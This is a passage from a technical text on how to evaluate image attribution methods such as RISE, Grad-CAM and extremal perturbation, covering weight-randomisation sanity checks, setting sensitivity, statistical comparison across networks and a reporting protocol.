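In 2019, Fong and colleagues ran the test on extremal perturbation, using the dual variant. They randomised the weights of VGG16 from its last fully connected layer down to its first convolutional layer and reported that the masks changed significantly. They showed the masks but gave no similarity scores.

A changed mask is weaker evidence of dependence on the weights than a changed gradient map, because a mask search can produce different masks even when the network stays the same. A numerical test would need to measure that variation first. It would also need to allow for masks overlapping by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 10 per cent of the picture share about 1 per cent of it and together cover about 19 per cent, so their overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, is about 0.05.

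In July 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues measured the overlap for SEAMS, their related mask method, by comparing masks for 100 ImageNet pictures before and after randomising all the weights. The overlap was 0.042, about what unrelated masks would have if each covered 8 per cent of the picture. The correlation was 0.278, so the masks still had something in common, perhaps because both tended to cover the centre or strong edges.

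*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) provides some evidence on methods like RISE. It also uses masks, but to explain the similarity a network assigns to two pictures, such as a bee and a fly. With 1,000 masks, shuffling the weights from the top layer down gave rank correlations with the original map between −0.24 and 0.28. Shuffling one layer alone gave 0.92, so the map hardly depended on that layer's weights. Shuffling another layer alone gave 0.51.

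RISE should pass this test easily, but passing would be little evidence in its favor. If a random network gives nearly the same score to every masked picture, its RISE map consists of sampling error and will not resemble the trained network's map. A test in TorchRay would need different random seeds for the two maps, because the default seed gives both the same masks and some of the same sampling error.

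### How recent papers use the test

Many recent papers still use the original design. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises a transformer from the top and judges the maps by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the absolute rank correlation, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* measures change as one minus the absolute correlation. Both measures treat the sign-flipped map in the table as unchanged.

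The scaling paper randomises the weights of ten randomly chosen layers in each network. Ten layers are more than half of an 18-layer network but less than 7 per cent of a 152-layer one, so the map may change less in a larger network only because more of the network is still trained.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary check, but it still calls the configuration with the lowest similarity the best. It also randomises only the last three layers of VGG16, so every convolutional layer keeps its trained weights.

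### What a pass and a fail establish

Failing the test is strong evidence against a map if all the network's weights have been randomized, its output has changed and the map's signed values are still nearly the same. The map then reflects the picture and the network's architecture, and it cannot show whether the network learned to rely on dry grass. The result applies only to the network and task tested, since guided backpropagation failed on ordinary ImageNet pictures but responded to training on Yona and Greenfeld's pairs. If only the absolute values stay the same, the cause may be how the researcher processed the map.

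Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the test necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the output as a heatmap. Changing any weight would change the whole map, so the program would pass with a near-perfect score, even though its map would contain no information about which pixels the network used.

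## Setting up a comparison whose result means something

Two researchers can run the same methods on the same network and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different images, settings or numbers of repeats. These choices can matter as much as the score they use to compare the methods.

### Why a few pictures mislead

Papers that propose a method usually compare it with older ones on a handful of pictures. Suppose the new method is only as good as an old one, and gives the better map on half of all pictures. An author who looks through 20 pictures has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least four on which the new method is better. If it is better on only one picture in five, the chance is still 59 per cent. The author need not be dishonest to show only those four, since it is natural to illustrate an improvement with pictures that show it clearly.

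Rao and colleagues replaced hand-picked examples with aggregate maps. They used their grids of four pictures, in which the correct cell is always in the same place. For the top-left cell, they took the following steps.

1. Make one map per grid and compute its grid score.
2. Sort the maps from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Divide them into six bins at 2, 5, 50, 95 and 98 per cent of the way down the list.
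4. Average the maps in each bin, pixel by pixel.

With 500 grids, the bins contain 10, 15, 225, 225, 15 and 10 maps. Rao and colleagues made the end bins small because most methods behaved consistently on the bulk of the pictures and differently at the extremes. Six equal bins of about 83 maps would hide the ten worst maps by averaging them with about 73 better ones. They also printed single examples from the first and last bins, always using the middle map in the bin so they could not choose a flattering one.

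If the noise in 225 speckled maps is independent, averaging reduces it by a factor of 15, so the average looks much smoother than any map a user would see. Averaging also requires pictures with a common layout. In ordinary photographs the object is in a different place each time, so the average would be a blob near the centre. For those, a researcher can still sort the maps by score and print the ones at fixed percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th.

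### Methods run at unequal strength

RISE uses 8,000 masks by default in Facebook Research's TorchRay, but Rao and colleagues used 1,000, which makes its sampling error almost three times as large. In the same study, occlusion moved a 16-pixel patch in steps of 8 pixels over grids 448 pixels wide. That makes about 3,000 positions, so occlusion ran the network three times as often as RISE.

Fong and colleagues' paper on extremal perturbation describes a search of 1,600 steps, but TorchRay's default is 800. In the paper, the area weight doubles twice, from 300 to 1,200, while in the released code it rises gradually to about 4,900. A researcher who runs the default settings and cites the paper is therefore testing a somewhat different procedure from the one in the paper.

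In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much such settings matter. They used 1,735 ImageNet pictures and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to the picture. They changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults.

The occlusion maps depended heavily on patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the output. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which users do not know in advance if they need the map to find the object.

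A score can also vary when the map barely changes. When Bansal and colleagues changed the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, the maps stayed almost identical by SSIM, but the localisation score had a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of its mean on the two ordinary networks.

Averaging over a dataset hides much of this sensitivity. In LIME, changing the number of patches moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the random seed did. Part of that ratio comes from averaging over 1,735 pictures. A new seed raises the score on some pictures and lowers it on others, so averaging shrinks its effect by a factor of roughly 42, the square root of 1,735. Changing the number of patches can shift the scores of many pictures in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shift. The seed can therefore matter a good deal to someone looking at one map, even if it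 barely affects a benchmark.

In Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 mask method, the number of search steps affected the average insertion score 74 times as much as the seed did, and the blur radius affected it 17 times as much as the seed. Extremal perturbation is the successor to that method, so the difference between its results at 800 and 1,600 steps needs checking.

Settings that work well for one dataset or model may not suit another. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that the best settings varied between datasets and models in a related field, where methods trace a model's output to its training examples instead of to pixels. It also found that changing one setting altered how much another mattered.

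### Equal tuning or equal computing time

Tuning every method equally is one way to make a comparison fair. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that no single number measures how good an explanation is overall, so there is nothing to tune against automatically. The scores also have their own settings. A researcher can still tune all the methods on one score if the final comparison also includes a different kind of score.

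Tuning by eye is riskier. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 became smoother, but also more like the plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has different weights and much lower accuracy. The smoother maps had apparently lost some of what distinguished the two networks.

Equal tuning is also hard to define. Grad-CAM on VGG16 has one main setting, the choice of one of 13 convolutional layers. Trying three values each for RISE's cell size, keep probability and number of masks gives 27 combinations. Trying more settings also gives a method more chances to score well by chance. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 0.02, the best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is. Choosing the settings on one set of pictures and comparing the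 methods on another avoids this bias.

The alternative is to give every method the same computing time. Nishankar and colleagues measured the average time per map over 1,000 pictures and, for the methods below, eight networks:

| Method | Time per map (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | 27 |
| Gradient | 32 |
| Integrated gradients | 480 |
| RISE | 670 |
| LIME | 1,488 |
| Occlusion | 11,011 |

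If every method were limited to 670 milliseconds, occlusion could test only about a sixteenth of its patch positions, so the patch would have to move four times as far at each step. But the times in the table depend partly on the software. SmoothGrad computes several gradients and the gradient method computes only one, yet SmoothGrad is faster in the table, perhaps because of start-up costs or differences in how the software groups its calculations.

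The number of passes through the network does not depend on the graphics card. With TorchRay's defaults, RISE needs 8,000 forward passes, which cover every class. Extremal perturbation needs 800 forward and 800 backward passes for each area and class. Using four areas for both the dog and the cat therefore takes 6,400 forward and 6,400 backward passes, or 12,800 of each with the 1,600 steps in the paper. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass per class.

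Comparing methods at equal computing time is useful for someone with a fixed time limit, such as a hospital that needs a map within a second. It is a poor way to judge which idea is better, partly because Grad-CAM cannot use extra time. For that purpose, each method should run until more computing no longer changes its score, and the paper should report separately how much computing each method used.

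### Repeats, intervals and the number of networks

Fong and colleagues averaged their pointing-game results for RISE and extremal perturbation over three runs, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Nishankar and colleagues used a single seed, so that variation can't be estimated from their results.

Results also vary with the choice of pictures. Suppose two methods hit the object in 860 and 840 of the same 1,000 pictures. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about −0.01 to 0.05, which includes zero. But on most pictures both methods hit or both miss, and those pictures don't show which method is better. If 60 pictures are hits for the first method only and 40 for the second only, comparing the methods picture by picture narrows the interval to about 0.00 to 0.04. For other scores, the researcher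 can use a bootstrap, which draws 1,000 pictures at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval.

An interval over pictures applies only to the network and dataset tested, and rankings often change with both. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, used removal tests to rank eight methods on six convolutional networks and four picture collections. They counted two rankings as strongly correlated if the rank correlation was above 0.8. This held for 2 of 18 pairs that differed only in the network and 5 of 18 that differed only in the pictures. The threshold is strict, since swapping the first and fourth of eight methods is enough to bring the correlation below it. But some changes were large. Guided backpropagation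 did very well with VGG19 on ImageNet but came third from last with the same network on food photographs.

The rankings barely changed between stages of one training run, so testing a method on several saved versions of the same network adds little evidence. Testing it on other architectures and datasets is a better use of effort.

Duan and colleagues combined 26 rankings into one list, with input times gradient first and DeConvNet last. They expect the distortions caused by altered pictures to average out over many cases. This may happen if the distortions vary from case to case, but adding cases will not remove a distortion that always favours the same kind of map.

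Comparing attribution methods across networks requires a statistical test that allows for changes in their ranking from one network to another. Nishankar and colleagues used the Friedman test.

1. On each network, rank the methods from best to worst.
2. Average each method's ranks over the networks.
3. Calculate how often the averages would be this far apart if the ranking on every network were random.

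With 11 methods, random rankings would give each one an average rank near 6. For the pointing game, averages as far apart as the real ones would arise by chance about once in 7,000 times. This shows that some methods differ but not which ones. A follow-up, the Nemenyi test, gives the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of networks, and q is a constant that allows for the many pairs being compared. For 11 methods at the usual 5 per cent level, q is about 3.22. With eight networks, the critical difference is 3.22 × √(132 / 48) = 5.34. The largest possible gap is 10, between a method that always comes first and one that always comes last, so the average ranks of two methods must differ by more than half that for the difference to be significant. Detecting a gap of two ranks would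 take about 57 networks. Using more pictures makes each network's ranking more accurate but doesn't increase N.

The test also ignores the size of the differences, since leads of 0.01 and 0.40 can both count as one rank. It treats the networks as independent, although two of the eight belong to the EfficientViT family.

Even if no method is consistently ahead across all eight networks, methods can differ clearly on one network when scores are averaged over many pictures. On faithfulness correlation, which compares attribution totals with changes in the output, the Friedman test found no sign of a difference between methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues also note that scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.23, larger than any gap between methods. But the average over 1,000 pictures would have a standard error of only about 0.007, so the gap of 0.14 between SmoothGrad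 and Grad-CAM++ on MaxViT-S would be well beyond chance.

Testing several scores also raises the risk that one will look significant by luck. Nishankar and colleagues ran five tests and corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by five. The correction raised the p-value for a second faithfulness score from 0.011 to 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05. They rightly call this result inconclusive, since a test on eight networks could easily miss a real difference.

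### A reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, proposes ten things that authors should report with any attribution result. The right-hand column applies them to TorchRay's RISE map for the dog.

| What to report | RISE map for "bulldog" |
|---|---|
| Model, training and the output explained | VGG16 trained on ImageNet; sigmoid of the score for class 245 |
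| Unit of attribution and changes made for display | Pixels; min-max scaling of each map |
| Baseline | Average ImageNet colour |
| How the method hides features | Random 7 by 7 grids, enlarged, with half the cells kept on average |
| Path or sampling design | 8,000 independent masks |
| Mathematical guarantees | None that the values add up to the class score |
| Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Seed 0, plus the variation between several other seeds |
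| Result of a sanity check | Change in the map after randomising the weights |
| Faithfulness and stability scores | Deletion score; change in the map after small changes to the picture |
| Known weaknesses | Credit spills onto neighbouring pixels; masked pictures look unnatural |

The survey's example of a completed list, for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, is one short paragraph. It includes the width of the blur used as the baseline and the error from using 200 steps instead of 2,000. The survey offers the list as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. For comparing image methods, it has no items for the saliency layer, how the authors chose their pictures, or how many settings they tried.

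The survey also proposes a check to make before reporting that two methods disagree. The researcher should confirm that both explain the same output in the same units, compare their baselines and ways of hiding features, and measure each one's approximation error against a longer run. They should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. With TorchRay's defaults, RISE and extremal perturbation fail the check because RISE explains a sigmoid and fills with grey, while extremal perturbation explains the raw score and fills with blur. Applied strictly, the check would rule out reporting almost any disagreement between backpropagation and perturbation methods, because these methods hide features differently or not at all. A user can still reasonably ask which of them works better for a particular task.

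### A protocol for the dog-and-cat picture

Suppose the aim is to find out which of TorchRay's methods best identifies what VGG16 used to score the dog.

1. Explain the same number with every method, here the class score before softmax, and take the class names from the network's own list. In TorchRay, this means using the plain reward for extremal perturbation instead of the contrastive one, and removing the sigmoid from RISE. RISE should then also divide each pixel's total by the sum of its mask values, because a large average raw score would otherwise magnify the sampling error. If the methods explain different numbers, a difference between their maps is not evidence that either is wrong.

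2. State the layer. TorchRay's examples read gradient maps at the input, contrastive excitation maps at the second pooling layer and Grad-CAM maps at the end of the convolutional part. Compare the methods at their usual layers, then compare the backpropagation methods again at one shared layer, which any claim about their rules requires.

3. Fix the settings in advance and repeat the runs. Use 8,000 masks and five different seeds for RISE, and both 800 and 1,600 steps for extremal perturbation. If two RISE maps differ from each other as much as they differ from the Grad-CAM map, this picture gives no grounds for saying that RISE and Grad-CAM disagree.

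4. Save the raw maps, with their signs and at their original resolution. TorchRay's gradient function returns absolute values, so save the gradient itself, which takes about 600 kilobytes per class. Otherwise nobody can check a claim that the ranking holds under a different treatment of signs or scaling.

5. Draw both classes with shared limits. For each method, take the limits from the dog and cat maps together, and print them in the original units. For RISE, subtract each class's average score over all masks first. A method whose two maps look the same cannot support a claim about "bulldog" in particular. With separate limits, the figure cannot show whether the evidence for one animal is stronger than for the other.

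6. Compare regions of equal area. Average each map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keep the 20 highest of the 196 blocks, about 10 per cent of the picture. Hide the rest and record the dog's score, once with blur and once with the average colour, because extremal perturbation searched for its region using blur. The blocks prevent a speckled map from producing thousands of scattered pixels, though they lose any detail smaller than 16 pixels. If the areas differed, a higher score might only mean that more of the picture was visible.

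7. Add random and central regions. A rectangle of 4 by 5 blocks has the same area and fits on the grid in 110 positions, few enough to test them all. Also test 100 random sets of 20 separate blocks, since some methods will select scattered blocks. If the most central rectangle keeps the score as high as a method's region does, the result is no evidence that the method found anything specific to this picture.

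8. Use at least two kinds of score. Besides the kept-region test, draw outlines around the dog and the cat by hand, and compute each map's energy fraction inside them. Outlines alone cannot support a claim of faithfulness, and the kept-region score alone cannot rule out an artefact of the fill.

9. Repeat the comparison on pictures chosen by a rule, such as every COCO picture that contains both a dog and a cat, with several networks trained on COCO's classes. Report the difference between methods with an interval over pictures, and show the results for each network separately. The original photograph can only support claims about how the methods behaved on that photograph.
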